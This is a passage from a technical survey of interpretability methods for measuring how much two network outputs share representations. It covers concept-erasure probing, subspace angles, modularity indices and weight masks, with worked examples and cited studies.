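Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did not lower accuracy. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removing a property was only about 0.09. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at this point, so the result applies only to this layer. When they hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy, but only by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

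The bottom rows are less reliable because BERT's layer has 768 units, so removing 738 directions destroys almost all the information in it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests, and in two of them removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones. The paper then tried two methods that change the activations less. Mean projection removes one direction per category, pointing from the average of the other categories to the average of that one. The second method, introduced in *LEACE* (2023), uses a formula that makes every unit uncorrelated with the concept while changing the activations as little as possible.

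For grammatical relations, both methods removed 41 directions instead of 779. Word prediction accuracy fell to 79.5% with mean projection and 86.8% with LEACE. Removing 41 random directions left it near 94%. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but the estimated effect shrank from 85 percentage points to between 7 and 15.

A second control adds the correct labels back to the edited activations and retrains the layers that follow. If the labels restore performance, the loss of that property can account for the earlier drop. With the original method, Elazar and colleagues recovered only 73.8% accuracy for grammatical relations, which suggests that the method had also removed other information.

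LEACE guarantees only that no linear trace of the target property remains. More powerful edits can also remove nonlinear traces, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that they may cause more collateral damage, which makes it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to that property.

### From one probe to a measure of sharing

There are three ways to use probes to compare two outputs, A and B.

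A perfect probe for A outputs A, so if we test it on B, its score is the correlation between the two outputs (0.5 in the three-feature layer), which we could have calculated without looking inside the network.

The transfer test is more informative if we keep the variable the same and change the task. Suppose we ask a language model to judge the grammar of "Nine dogs chases seven cats", and train a probe on activations after the instruction to detect whether the subject is plural. We then ask the model to add the numbers in the same sentences, and apply the probe without retraining it. If it still works, the same direction carries the variable in both tasks. If it fails but a newly trained probe succeeds, the information is present in both tasks but in different directions. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) found a similar split between word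 classes in BERT, which uses separate encodings of grammatical number for nouns and verbs.

A second measure is the angle between the two probes' weights. In the three-feature layer, the probes recover the heads' own weights, so the cosine is again 0.5.

The third measure is removal. A's readout direction, scaled to length 1, is a = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Subtracting each input's component along a changes the layer from (x1, x2, x3) to

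((x1 − x2)/2, (x2 − x1)/2, x3).

A is now always zero because its two terms cancel. B's head outputs (x2 − x1)/2 + x3, which differs from the original B by (x1 + x2)/2. This error has variance σ²/2, which is the 25% loss seen in the ablation results. Retraining B's probe doesn't help, so 75% of B's variance remains predictable.

Whether 25% is a large loss depends on the size of the layer. When the features have equal variance and don't correlate, removing a random direction from a d-dimensional layer eliminates an average of 1/d of B's variance. In the three-feature layer that average is 33%, so removing A's direction affects B less than removing a typical random one. In a 768-dimensional layer it is 0.13%, so a 25% loss would be strong evidence of overlap.

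### When features are correlated

All three measures agree in the three-feature layer because its features are independent and have the same variance. Real features are often correlated, and then the angle between probe weights can be misleading.

Suppose A uses only x1 and B uses only x3. Both features have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The heads' weights are at right angles. But researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, and because the features are correlated, this penalty shifts some of the weight in A's probe from x1 onto x3. If the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, A's probe puts 0.725 on x1 and 0.225 on x3, and B's probe does the reverse. The cosine between the probes is 0.57. Each probe still accounts for 98.5% of its output's variance, so a researcher couldn't tell from the scores that the directions are wrong.

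Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely partly on the wrong feature without losing accuracy, even when the right feature alone gives perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary between two categories to the nearest example. For example, four people could have coordinates (1, 1), (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1), where the sign of the first coordinate gives gender and the sign of the second gives profession. A probe for gender that uses only the first coordinate makes no errors and has a margin of 1. A probe that weights both coordinates equally also makes no errors but has a margin of 1.41, so training produces the second probe.

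Removing that probe's direction moves the first two people to (0, 0), which erases their profession. It moves the other two to (2, −2) and (−2, 2), where their gender is still visible. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the network's judgement of profession had depended on gender. Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks on four datasets. As the correlation between the main task and the unwanted concept rose, repeated removal took out more of the features the main task needed, until the classifier did no better than chance.

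With a trunk and two heads, we can read the heads' weights instead of training probes. But correlated features also make "removing A" ambiguous. If we set x1 to zero, A's head fails completely and B is unaffected, though a new probe could still recover 81% of A's variance from x3. If we instead use LEACE to make A linearly unpredictable, it sets x1 to zero and replaces x3 with x3 − 0.9x1, which removes 81% of B's variance. The first edit tests whether B's head depends on the direction that A's head uses. The second measures how much of B is linearly predictable from A.

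*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) makes a related distinction about how to check that information has been removed. If the aim is to explain a frozen network, the probes that check the edit shouldn't be trained on the edited activations, because the network can't relearn what it has lost. If the aim is to keep a protected attribute from anyone who later trains on the activations, the relevant test is to retrain the probes on the edited activations.

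Some methods try to spare the other task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses SPLINCE, which removes every linear trace of a concept A but preserves the activations' covariance with a chosen task label B. This is useful to an engineer who wants to remove A and keep B, but it is a poor way to measure sharing because any damage score based on covariance with B would be zero by construction.

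### What an actor and a critic need

Reinforcement-learning agents are a good test case because their two outputs have clear, distinct functions. Training raises the policy head's probabilities for actions that turned out better than the value head predicted, and reduces the squared error of those predictions. Garcin and colleagues compared shared and separate representations by measuring information directly instead of training probes.

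The mutual information between two variables is

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

where H, the entropy, is the average number of bits needed to specify a variable's value. If a layer reveals exactly which of 200 equally common levels the agent is playing, it has log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits of information about the level. Garcin and colleagues estimated these quantities from 4,096 moments of play per agent, using the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours. This method can detect nonlinear relationships that a linear probe would miss. Like a probe, though, it only shows that information is present.

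Let Z be a representation, Z′ the representation one step later, L the level, V the reward collected from that moment to the end of the episode, and A the action taken between Z and Z′. The table gives the changes relative to a shared representation for agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm, on the 16 Procgen benchmark games.

| Measure | What a high value makes possible | Separate actor | Separate critic |
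|---|---|---|---|
| I(Z;L) | identifying the training level | −20% | +35% |
| I(Z;V) | predicting the state's value | +37% | +41% |
| I((Z,Z′);A) | identifying the action between two states | +23% | −48% |
| I(Z;Z′) | telling successive states from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

Every quantity except value moved in opposite directions for the two networks. Garcin and colleagues explain why with an imaginary factory, where an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The agent earns more for correct decisions, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part.

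The actor needs only two internal states, one for parts it should accept and one for parts it should reject. These states reveal the action but nothing about the next part. The critic needs a different state for each possible value, and the value depends on how many parts are left. That number predicts the next state well, since it falls by one at each step, and it also helps identify the level, since only long levels have high values. But it doesn't reveal whether the current part is defective. An agent that knew only how many parts were left would do best to reject everything, so that the episode never ended early.

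Garcin and colleagues define an optimal representation as one that allows the lowest possible loss with the fewest possible states. By that definition, no single representation can be optimal for both heads. With up to five parts left, the actor needs two states and the critic needs five, but a shared representation needs ten. This result depends on requiring the fewest possible states. A shared layer with room for all ten would let both heads perform perfectly, so the argument matters most when capacity is limited or the extra information is harmful.

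The extra information can do harm through overfitting. Garcin and colleagues prove that the gap between an agent's average reward on its training levels and on all levels is at most

√(2D² · I(Z;L) / |L|),

where Z is the actor's representation, |L| is the number of training levels and D is the width of the range of possible values. With Procgen's 200 training levels, cutting the actor's information about the level by 20% lowers this limit by about 11%. The limit isn't a prediction, however, and an agent can carry more information about levels and still generalise better.

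### Where the value information came from

The actor's 37% gain in value information is surprising, because nothing in its own training rewards it for predicting value. To explain the gain, Garcin and colleagues also measured how much value information the agents' observations contained, and calculated the share that each representation extracted. The shares were nearly the same, at 89.3% for the shared representation and 90.1% for the separate actor. The gain came from a change in the observations. The critic's estimates enter the actor's updates and so steer the agent towards situations that contain more information about value.

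The same calculation gives a different result for levels. The shared representation extracted 65.2% of the information about the level, the separate actor 52.3% and the separate critic 88.4%. The observations hardly changed, because the agent doesn't choose which level it plays, so the two separate networks did extract different amounts. Comparing probe accuracies alone would not have distinguished differences in extraction from differences in the observations.

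These figures compare separate networks with a shared one, so they indicate what information each output tends to extract when it doesn't share a network with the other. They don't measure overlap inside a shared trunk, where two outputs that need different information might still use many of the same directions. A researcher could test for that overlap by removing the direction that the value head reads, measuring how much the action probabilities change, and comparing the result with the effect of removing random directions. Garcin and colleagues don't report such a test.

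### Why separation may help, and the case for sharing

Separate networks also scored better, but specialisation is only one possible reason. Garcin and colleagues cite two others from earlier work: the two heads' gradients no longer conflict, and a critic can train on the same data more often than an actor before it overfits. They regard these explanations as compatible with their own. They ruled out size alone as the reason, because the separate networks outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters.

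The training settings make the second explanation hard to rule out. The shared network made three passes over each batch of data, while the separate actor made one and the separate critic made nine. The separate critic therefore had more opportunity to memorise levels than the shared network, and the separate actor had less. This could produce the observed changes in level information even if the two outputs need the same information. Training the separate networks with three passes each would show whether this explanation is right.

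Other evidence favours sharing. The phasic policy gradient (PPG) algorithm pools the data from 32 rounds of policy training, then trains the actor's layers to predict value as well, with a penalty for changing the policy. It performs much better than shared PPO, even though its separate actor extracts 75.5% of the information about the level. Garcin and colleagues found that training the actor to predict value improved performance only when the batches were large and diverse. They suggest that the actor learns facts about value from such batches that hold across levels, which would make the quality of the shared information more important than the amount.

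Huh (2021), in *Mix and Mask Actor-Critic Methods*, argues that features learned for one output are often useful for the other, though one objective can dominate or interfere with the other. He compared the hidden layers of policy and value networks before and after training, averaging over 100 random seeds. When the networks were separate, their layers became more similar, especially in the middle. When they shared a trunk, their layers became less similar after the split. This is consistent with the two outputs needing some of the same information, which a trunk can compute before the heads specialise. But separate networks can also become more similar because they learn from the same data, and Huh tested his methods only on a simple control problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart.

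### Transferring a learned intervention

Removal tests start from a direction that predicts a variable. Another method is to choose a direction by its effect on the output, then test whether it has the same effect in another task. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, did this with sentences such as "I know who the man liked". Here "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes earlier in the sentence. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. The sentence can end there, whereas "I know that the man liked" needs another word, such as "him".

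Let s be the activations from the sentence with the gap and b those from the sentence without it, both at the same layer and position. The intervention replaces b with

b + (s·a − b·a)a,

where a is a direction of length 1. This gives b the value that s has along a and leaves everything perpendicular to a unchanged. With the model frozen, training searches for the a that makes the model continue the second sentence as if it were the first. The researchers then apply the same a to a different construction, such as "It was the boy that the man liked".

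They tested seven filler-gap constructions in Pythia language models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, and two other tasks as controls. One control was agreement between subject and verb ("the boy is", "the boys are"), which spans a similar distance but has no gap. In the other, the verb alone ("ran" or "liked") determined whether the model should end the sentence or add an object. This control matters because a direction near the output might only represent "end the sentence here", in which case it would transfer between any two tasks with the same pair of possible next words.

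Directions trained on some constructions also worked on constructions left out of training. In single-clause sentences, they worked significantly better on these constructions than on either control at every position. The effect was usually stronger when both constructions involved people or both involved things, although this makes no difference to the grammar. Embedded questions and relative clauses benefited least from directions learned on other constructions. For each position, the researchers report the layer with the largest effect, so the result shows that the constructions share a usable direction at some layer, but the model may still process them differently at others.

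Transfer was also unequal in the two directions, which a symmetric measure such as an angle can't capture. It tended to be stronger from common constructions and to rare ones. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that the model has too few training examples of rare constructions to develop separate mechanisms for them, so it reuses those of similar common ones. The explanation is tentative because the study covered only seven constructions, and there were exceptions, such as relative clauses, which were the most common construction but transferred poorly. The researchers attribute this to their grammatical differences from the rest.

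They also applied directions learned on single-clause sentences to sentences with two clauses between the filler and the gap. The directions worked up to the first noun, where nothing in the sentence yet shows that a second clause is coming. Their effect dropped at the first verb, which must be able to introduce another clause, as "say" and "know" can, and then recovered gradually until the final verb, where the gap appears.

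## Separating functions into units and subspaces

We can use a transfer test to look for what two tasks share. We can also look for what they don't share by trying to divide a layer into one part for each task, then checking whether damaging one part leaves performance on the other task intact. The simplest approach is to divide the layer unit by unit.

### Specialised units

In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. In the Anti task, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the DM1 task, it receives two stimuli and has to report the direction of the stronger one. On each trial, the input includes an instruction specifying the task.

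To measure how specialised a unit is, let Var_A be the variance of its activation across trials of task A, and Var_B its variance across trials of task B. The unit's fractional task variance is

FTV = (Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B).

A unit's fractional task variance (FTV) is 1 if the unit varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. A unit with a variance of 3 in task A and 1 in task B has an FTV of 0.5.

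Yang and colleagues found that the units of many networks fell into clusters, each of which varied mainly in a few related tasks. In one pair of tasks, the network receives stimuli on two channels and must judge one and ignore the other. The units formed three groups for this pair, one for each task and one that was equally active in both. Silencing a task-specific group made the network fail at that task and left the others intact, while silencing the common group impaired all the decision tasks. The task-specific groups resemble x1 and x3 in the three-feature layer, where the outputs are A = x1 + x2 and B = x2 + x3, and the common group resembles x2.

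The clusters were common in networks with softplus units, whose activations are positive and have no upper limit, but rare in networks with tanh units, whose activations stay between −1 and 1. Most tanh units varied about equally in both tasks of a pair.

But a low FTV doesn't show the functions are mixed. Suppose only x1 and x2 vary on trials of task A, and only x2 and x3 on trials of task B. If each unit holds one feature, the FTVs are 1, 0 and −1. If the layer is rotated so that its units hold (x1 + x3)/√2, x2 and (x1 − x3)/√2, all three FTVs are 0.

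FTV also doesn't measure what a unit's activity represents or whether anything depends on it. A unit that represents p in one task and q in the other has an FTV of 0 if p and q have equal variance, even if they are unrelated. A unit with no outgoing connections can have an FTV of 1. A unit that only signals which task is under way doesn't vary within either task, so its FTV is undefined. The silencing experiments therefore matter more than the clusters, because they test whether performance depends on the units.

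### Computations that several tasks reuse

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo studied what the clusters compute. They trained similar networks on 15 tasks and searched for fixed points, which are states where the network would remain if its input stayed constant. A ring of fixed points can store a direction, because each position on the ring stands for one direction and the network stays at the position it has reached. Driscoll and colleagues call such a structure and the activity around it a dynamical motif.

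To find out whether two tasks use the same motif, they mixed the two tasks' inputs,

(1 − α)u_A + αu_B,

and moved α from 0 to 1 in small steps, locating the fixed points at each step. If the relevant fixed points moved smoothly from their positions in one task to their positions in the other, the motif counted as shared. Two tasks that required memory for a direction used the same ring. Two categorisation tasks used the same pair of fixed points, which stored the category instead of the exact direction. But the fixed point jumped abruptly between a task that called for a delayed response away from the stimulus and one that called for an immediate response towards it. A jump is weaker evidence than a smooth path, because a different way of mixing the inputs might have avoided it.

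Silencing clusters supported the same account. When Driscoll and colleagues silenced the cluster most active during delayed responses, performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. In those tasks, the network still processed the stimulus almost normally, but its ring of fixed points no longer rotated into the directions that the output weights read.

They also tested whether a new task could reuse old motifs. They trained a network on two tasks, one that required responding in the opposite direction and another that required remembering a direction. They then froze all its weights and trained only the input signal for a task that combined the two requirements. The network learned this task about as quickly as networks that had been trained on all 14 other tasks. Learning was much slower and more variable if the earlier tasks didn't include responding in the opposite direction. This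 is good evidence of shared computation, although some networks built the missing motif through the new input signal alone.

Driscoll and colleagues also found that the stages of different tasks fell into similar groups in tanh and softplus networks. They inferred that tanh networks have clusters too, but that these don't line up with single units. Testing this requires a description of the layer that doesn't depend on its units.

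### Principal angles

Principal angles describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to the ones already chosen. If the columns of the matrices U and V are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles.

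For the features that A and B use, U contains the x1 and x2 directions and V contains the x2 and x3 directions. The only non-zero entry in UᵀV is a 1, the dot product of the x2 direction with itself. The singular values are 1 and 0, so the angles are 0° and 90°. The subspaces share the x2 direction, and each also has a direction perpendicular to the entire other subspace.

A rotation R changes U to RU and V to RV. Because RᵀR is the identity matrix,

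(RU)ᵀ(RV) = UᵀRᵀRV = UᵀV,

and the angles stay at 0° and 90° even if the rotation spreads every feature over every unit.

*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applies the measure to 20 recurrent networks, each trained on five choice tasks. While the networks received the task cue, four of the tasks occupied subspaces separated by small angles. The fifth task presented its options one after another, which requires working memory, and its subspace was nearly perpendicular to the rest. These subspaces come from recorded activity, so the angles, like other comparisons of activations, don't show which directions the network needs.

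The result also depends on which subspace we assign to each output. If we use the directions that the heads read, x1 + x2 and x2 + x3, there is only one angle, 60°. Both descriptions of the three-feature layer are correct, but only the one in terms of features shows that A and B share x2.

Stretching a layer, unlike rotating it, can change the angles between subspaces. For example, two lines 10° apart can become perpendicular if we stretch the layer enough in the right direction. But two subspaces that share a direction will still share one after any invertible linear map.

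### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues turn these geometric distinctions into three levels of modularity. They multiply a layer's activations h by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks,

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_res),

where z_A is for function A, z_B is for function B and the residual z_res holds everything else. The permitted kinds of Q define the levels:

- *Unit-level modularity* allows only permutations, which reorder the units without mixing them.
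- *Orthogonal modularity* also allows rotations.
- *Linear modularity* allows any invertible map whose condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, stays below a limit.

Each level includes the one before it. A rotation can separate two subspaces into different blocks only if they are perpendicular, while an invertible map can separate any two that have no direction in common.

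For recurrent networks, they train Q together with two linear readouts, f_A and f_B, to minimise

L(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λL_reg.

Here y_A and y_B are the correct outputs, L measures the error, and L_reg keeps Q within the permitted family. The objective rewards each block for containing enough information to perform its task, but it doesn't penalise a block for also containing information required for the other task.

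The ablation test checks for this. At every time step of a new trial, Saha and colleagues compute Qh, set z_A to zero, convert the result back with Q⁻¹ and let the network continue. They repeat the test with z_B. Their double-dissociation index is

DDI = max(min(D_A, D_B) − max(C_A, C_B), 0),

where D_A and D_B are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own block is ablated, and C_A and C_B are the drops when the other task's block is ablated.

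The test was run on ten tanh networks. Each network received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a context signal determined which of the two it had to report.

| Intervention | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Ablate the motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Ablate the colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Ablate the residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

These averages give an index of min(0.364, 0.314) − max(0.036, 0.026) = 0.28. That is high for this task, because a network reduced to guessing would still be right half the time, which would give an index of about 0.37. The separation appeared only with the invertible map, while permutations and rotations gave an index near zero for every block size tested.

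The last row shows that the separation was incomplete. Removing the residual reduced performance on both tasks by about 15 percentage points, so the residual contains something both tasks use.

A single number also doesn't show how clean a dissociation is. If each ablation lowered the score on its own task by 60 points and on the other task by 40, the index would be 0.2, even though both ablations substantially impaired both tasks. The separate drops are therefore worth reading along with the index.

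In the same networks, Saha and colleagues fitted one direction to predict the motion signal and another to predict the colour signal. The directions explained 77% and 76% of the variance in the two signals and were almost perpendicular. Removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Two directions can therefore predict their signals well and be almost perpendicular without either being necessary for its task.

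### The Anti and DM1 tasks

Saha and colleagues then trained networks of 256 units on 11 of Yang and colleagues' tasks and tried to separate Anti from DM1. They chose this pair because the two tasks seem to share no computation.

| Measure | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units with an FTV above 0.5 or below −0.5 | 74% | 30% |
| DDI with units sorted by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| DDI with a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
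| DDI with an invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus network is modular at every level. In the tanh network, sorting units by FTV produces no double dissociation. Training a permutation to find a better sorting raises the index only to 0.08, while rotation raises it much more. This supports Driscoll and colleagues' inference that the separation exists in tanh networks but doesn't line up with the units.

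The softplus results also indicate how precise the search is. The index falls from 0.73 at the orthogonal level to 0.70 at the linear level, although Saha and colleagues describe it as rising from the unit level through the orthogonal to the linear level. Every rotation is also an invertible map, so the best invertible map can't be worse than the best rotation, and the training must have missed a better one. Differences of a few hundredths therefore mean little, and a low index could sometimes reflect a failed search.

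The figures for invertible maps are also the best results across all the block sizes and condition-number limits that Saha and colleagues tried. They are suitable for testing whether a separation exists, but less suitable for estimating its typical size.

Two other pairs each match DM1 with a variant of it. One variant has a delay between the stimuli, so it needs working memory in addition to everything DM1 needs. In the other, the network must ignore a second channel. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for these pairs never exceeded 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks. The method separated the tasks that should be separable, but it failed on these pairs, whose tasks share their main computation.

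Even Anti and DM1 aren't entirely separate, because both tasks output a direction through the same 32 units and so use the same output weights. An index of 0.73 is compatible with this because the ablation can disable one task before its result reaches those weights.

### Content and style, syntax and meaning

Saha and colleagues also report separations in image and language models, but from a different kind of evidence. Their abstract describes these functions as dissociating under ablation, but their experiments test retrieval, by checking whether an input's nearest neighbours in a block share the right property with it. They don't remove a block and measure what the model can no longer do.

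The image models were trained on 640,000 images, made by redrawing each of 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings. One block was trained to place images of the same scene close together whatever their style, and the other to place images in the same style close together whatever their scene. The blocks were then tested on new scenes and styles.

For the language models, the sentences with the same meaning were paraphrases. A separate language model wrote sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words, such as one about whales breathing through blowholes and another about dolphins navigating through echoes.

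| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio | Syntax score | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Invertible map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The first two columns are for Swin-Base, an image model. A style ratio of 16.1 means neighbours in the style block matched an image's style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content block did. The last two columns are for Pythia 410M, a language model with 410 million weights. Each score is the retrieval accuracy of the intended block minus that of the other block, divided by the accuracy of the intended block. A score of 0 means the two blocks are equally accurate, and 1 means only the intended block retrieves anything correctly.

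Most other image models gave similar results, but ResNets had style ratios below 1.3 even for invertible maps. In language, the meaning score is harder to interpret because paraphrases often contain the same words, so the meaning block could partly record which words occur. The syntax score is less affected because the matching sentences had few words in common.

These results show that the layers contain some directions that vary with content but hardly at all with style, and others that vary with style but hardly at all with content. Like high probe accuracy, they don't show that the models use those directions. To settle this for images, Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content block and testing whether the model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures.

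### How much of the separation comes from the map

A flexible map trained to separate two functions might create a separation that the network itself doesn't have. Testing on new trials rules out one possible cause, that the map memorised the training trials. Running the whole network after the ablation also shows whether more than the new readouts depends on the blocks, since the network produces its answers with its own weights.

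Neither precaution corrects for the search for Q during training, when Saha and colleagues saved the version that scored best on a measure related to the index. They therefore ran two controls on the motion and colour networks, where the learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps with the same stretches but different orientations averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled targets averaged 0.010. No control map had an index as high as the learned map for the same network, so chance and flexibility alone don't explain the result.

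These controls still don't test whether the two functions share a feature. The three-feature layer shows this if we measure the drop in accuracy as the error in an output divided by that output's variance.

| Level | Direction removed for A | Loss in A | Loss in B | DDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | x1 | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Rotation | 15° from x1 + x2, 75° from x2 + x3 | 93% | 7% | 0.87 |
| Invertible map | x1 + x2, keeping x2 + x3 and x2 fixed | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

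The ablations for B mirror those for A. The losses in the second row are cos² 15° and cos² 75°. In the third row, the blocks are

z_A = x1 + x2, z_B = x2 + x3 and z_res = x2.

Setting z_A to zero while keeping the other two fixed replaces x1 with −x2, which removes A without affecting B. The index reaches its maximum even though both outputs depend on x2. A random map or one trained on shuffled targets would usually score lower, so this layer would pass the same controls.

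None of these divisions gives x2 to one output alone. Suppose one did, putting x2 in A's block, so that ablating the block removed every trace of x2 from the layer. The error in B would then be at least 50%, as it is when we remove x2 on its own, because the other features can't replace x2. This is true for permutations, rotations and invertible maps. With units, the index would fall to min(1, 0.5) − max(0.5, 0) = 0.

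Even a perfect double dissociation therefore doesn't show that the network computes the two outputs from different features. In the three-feature layer, an invertible map can separate the outputs x2 and x1 + x2, even though the second also uses x2, the first's only feature.

The trained recurrent networks are a harder test because their edited activations pass through a nonlinear network at every step and all their tasks use the same output units. The failure to separate DM1 from its delayed version suggests that the same trick doesn't easily work there with an invertible map. This makes it more likely that the index for Anti and DM1 reflects separate computation, though the two tasks may still share a smaller part.

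The limit on the condition number also matters. To make two lines at an angle θ perpendicular, a linear map needs a condition number of at least cot(θ/2), which is 1.7 for 60°, 11 for 10° and 115 for 1°. A successful separation therefore means that the original subspaces were already well apart if the limit is low, but little more than that they weren't identical if it is high.

Saha and colleagues found condition numbers of around 10,000 for some image-model settings, enough to make two lines about 0.01° apart perpendicular. They also found good separations across a wide range of lower condition numbers, so the result doesn't depend on the extreme values. Reporting the index at each limit on the condition number would show how much of the separation requires heavy stretching.

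They also tested the image method on a pair of functions chosen to be inseparable, the identity of a handwritten digit and the exact content of its image, which determines the digit. The method failed to separate them, while the same procedure separated content from style. This is evidence that the training doesn't always produce two selective blocks, but the pair is an extreme case. Two functions that share only some features would be a more demanding control.

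### Plaut's objection

Plaut raised a more general problem with inferring modules from damage. When he damaged his reading network, he found a double dissociation between abstract and concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* points out that standard neuropsychological reasoning would take this as evidence of a separate module for each kind of word, even though both kinds used both sets of connections he damaged.

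Individual lesions were even less informative. Random damage to either set of connections could sometimes produce either deficit, so the deficit in one damaged network didn't reliably show which set was damaged.

Bullinaria disputes Plaut's label but not his result. He and Nick Chater had earlier damaged networks with no separate modules and concluded that such networks show only single dissociations, provided they are large enough. In very small networks, single units can act as modules, so a double dissociation may be an artefact of size.

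His explanation comes from how such networks learn. When a reading network trains on "dint", its performance on "tint" improves because the two words follow the same rule. Training on "pint" makes its performance on "tint" worse. Regular words therefore reinforce one another and become more resistant to damage than irregular ones. Damage spread over the whole network should affect irregular words before regular ones, and the opposite should not occur.

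How often an item appears in training can reverse this order. Bullinaria reports that damage to a network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones, because frequent training also protects a word from damage. His rule therefore holds only when the researcher controls for training frequency. The same precaution applies to comparisons between tasks in larger networks, which may have been trained more on one task than on another.

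*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes apparent double dissociations to chance. Its model has only one route and one mechanism, but random damage produces a bell curve of results, with what look like patients with opposite deficits at the two ends. If the difference between two scores is normally distributed around zero, about 23 of every 1,000 random lesions will produce a difference more than two standard deviations above the mean, and another 23 will produce one more than two below. Someone who reported only the most extreme cases would find an apparent double dissociation.

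Researchers who study networks can avoid this problem more easily than neurologists can. They can repeat a lesion many times, report all the results and test a chosen lesion on new inputs. The random maps that Saha and colleagues tried, for example, make chance an unlikely explanation for the separation of motion and colour.

Others defended the use of damage but not a general rule. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) argued that damage still provides useful constraints on models with blurred boundaries between modules, using two models of spelling as examples. Chater concluded that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can't reliably reveal cognitive structure, and that researchers should judge each case together with other evidence.

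Saha and colleagues avoid part of the dispute by defining modularity as a double dissociation between subspaces. By a similar definition for connections, Plaut's network would count as modular if each lesion harmed its main target more than either lesion harmed the other kind of word. To support the claim that the network had separate mechanisms for abstract and concrete words, a researcher would also have to show that it could process each kind without the part that mainly serves the other.

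## Counting the weights two outputs share

Researchers need a more selective method than Plaut's random lesions to test whether a network can perform one task without the weights that serve another. One such method is a weight mask, which turns each weight on or off. The mask's settings are learned for one task at a time.

Working with weights also avoids a problem with units. Suppose a unit computes 3p + 5q, where p is non-zero only in grammar tasks and q only in arithmetic tasks. The unit is active in both, so a count of active units treats it as shared, even though the weight 3 matters only to grammar and the weight 5 only to arithmetic. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, compare units to wires for this reason. Weights can act as wires too, however, since this unit's outgoing weight carries its output in both tasks.

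### Learning a mask

Csordás and colleagues first train a network in the usual way and freeze its weights. They then give each weight i a trainable number l_i, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

σ(l_i) = 1/(1 + e^(−l_i)).

The probability starts at 0.9. At each training step, they set every switch on or off at random according to its probability and run the network on examples of one task. Gradient descent can't adjust an on/off value directly, because the output jumps when a switch flips. They therefore compute a smooth value for each switch,

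s_i = σ(l_i − log(log U₁ / log U₂)),

where U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The switch is on if s_i exceeds 0.5, which happens with probability σ(l_i), and training uses the slope of s_i to adjust l_i.

A penalty, α times the sum of all the l_i, pushes the probabilities down, so only weights the task needs are likely to stay. The final mask keeps every weight whose probability is above 0.5. The switches are all-or-nothing because a mask that could rescale weights might change the function the network computes.

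α should be high enough that the mask drops weights the task doesn't need, but not so high that it drops weights the task does need. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on all the tasks together. They raise α until performance starts to fall, then lower it until the masked network recovers, for example to more than 95% of its original performance.

They then run both tasks with the mask for task A, and again with its inverse, which keeps only the weights that the mask removed. The first network should perform only A if the mask has isolated A's weights, and the second should perform only B if B doesn't need those weights.

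### Intersection over union and intersection over minimum

Two masks also give a direct count of shared weights. Intersection over union (IoU), or the Jaccard index, divides the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides it by the size of the smaller mask. If output A needs 100 weights and output B needs 40, all of them among A's, the IoU is 40/100 = 0.4 and the IoMin is 40/40 = 1. An IoMin of 1 means that the larger mask contains every weight in the smaller one.

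Random masks also overlap. If two independent random masks each keep a fraction p of N weights, they share p²N weights on average, and their union contains (2p − p²)N on average. The expected IoU is therefore about p/(2 − p), and the expected IoMin is about p.

| Weights kept by each mask | IoU by chance | IoMin by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.90 |

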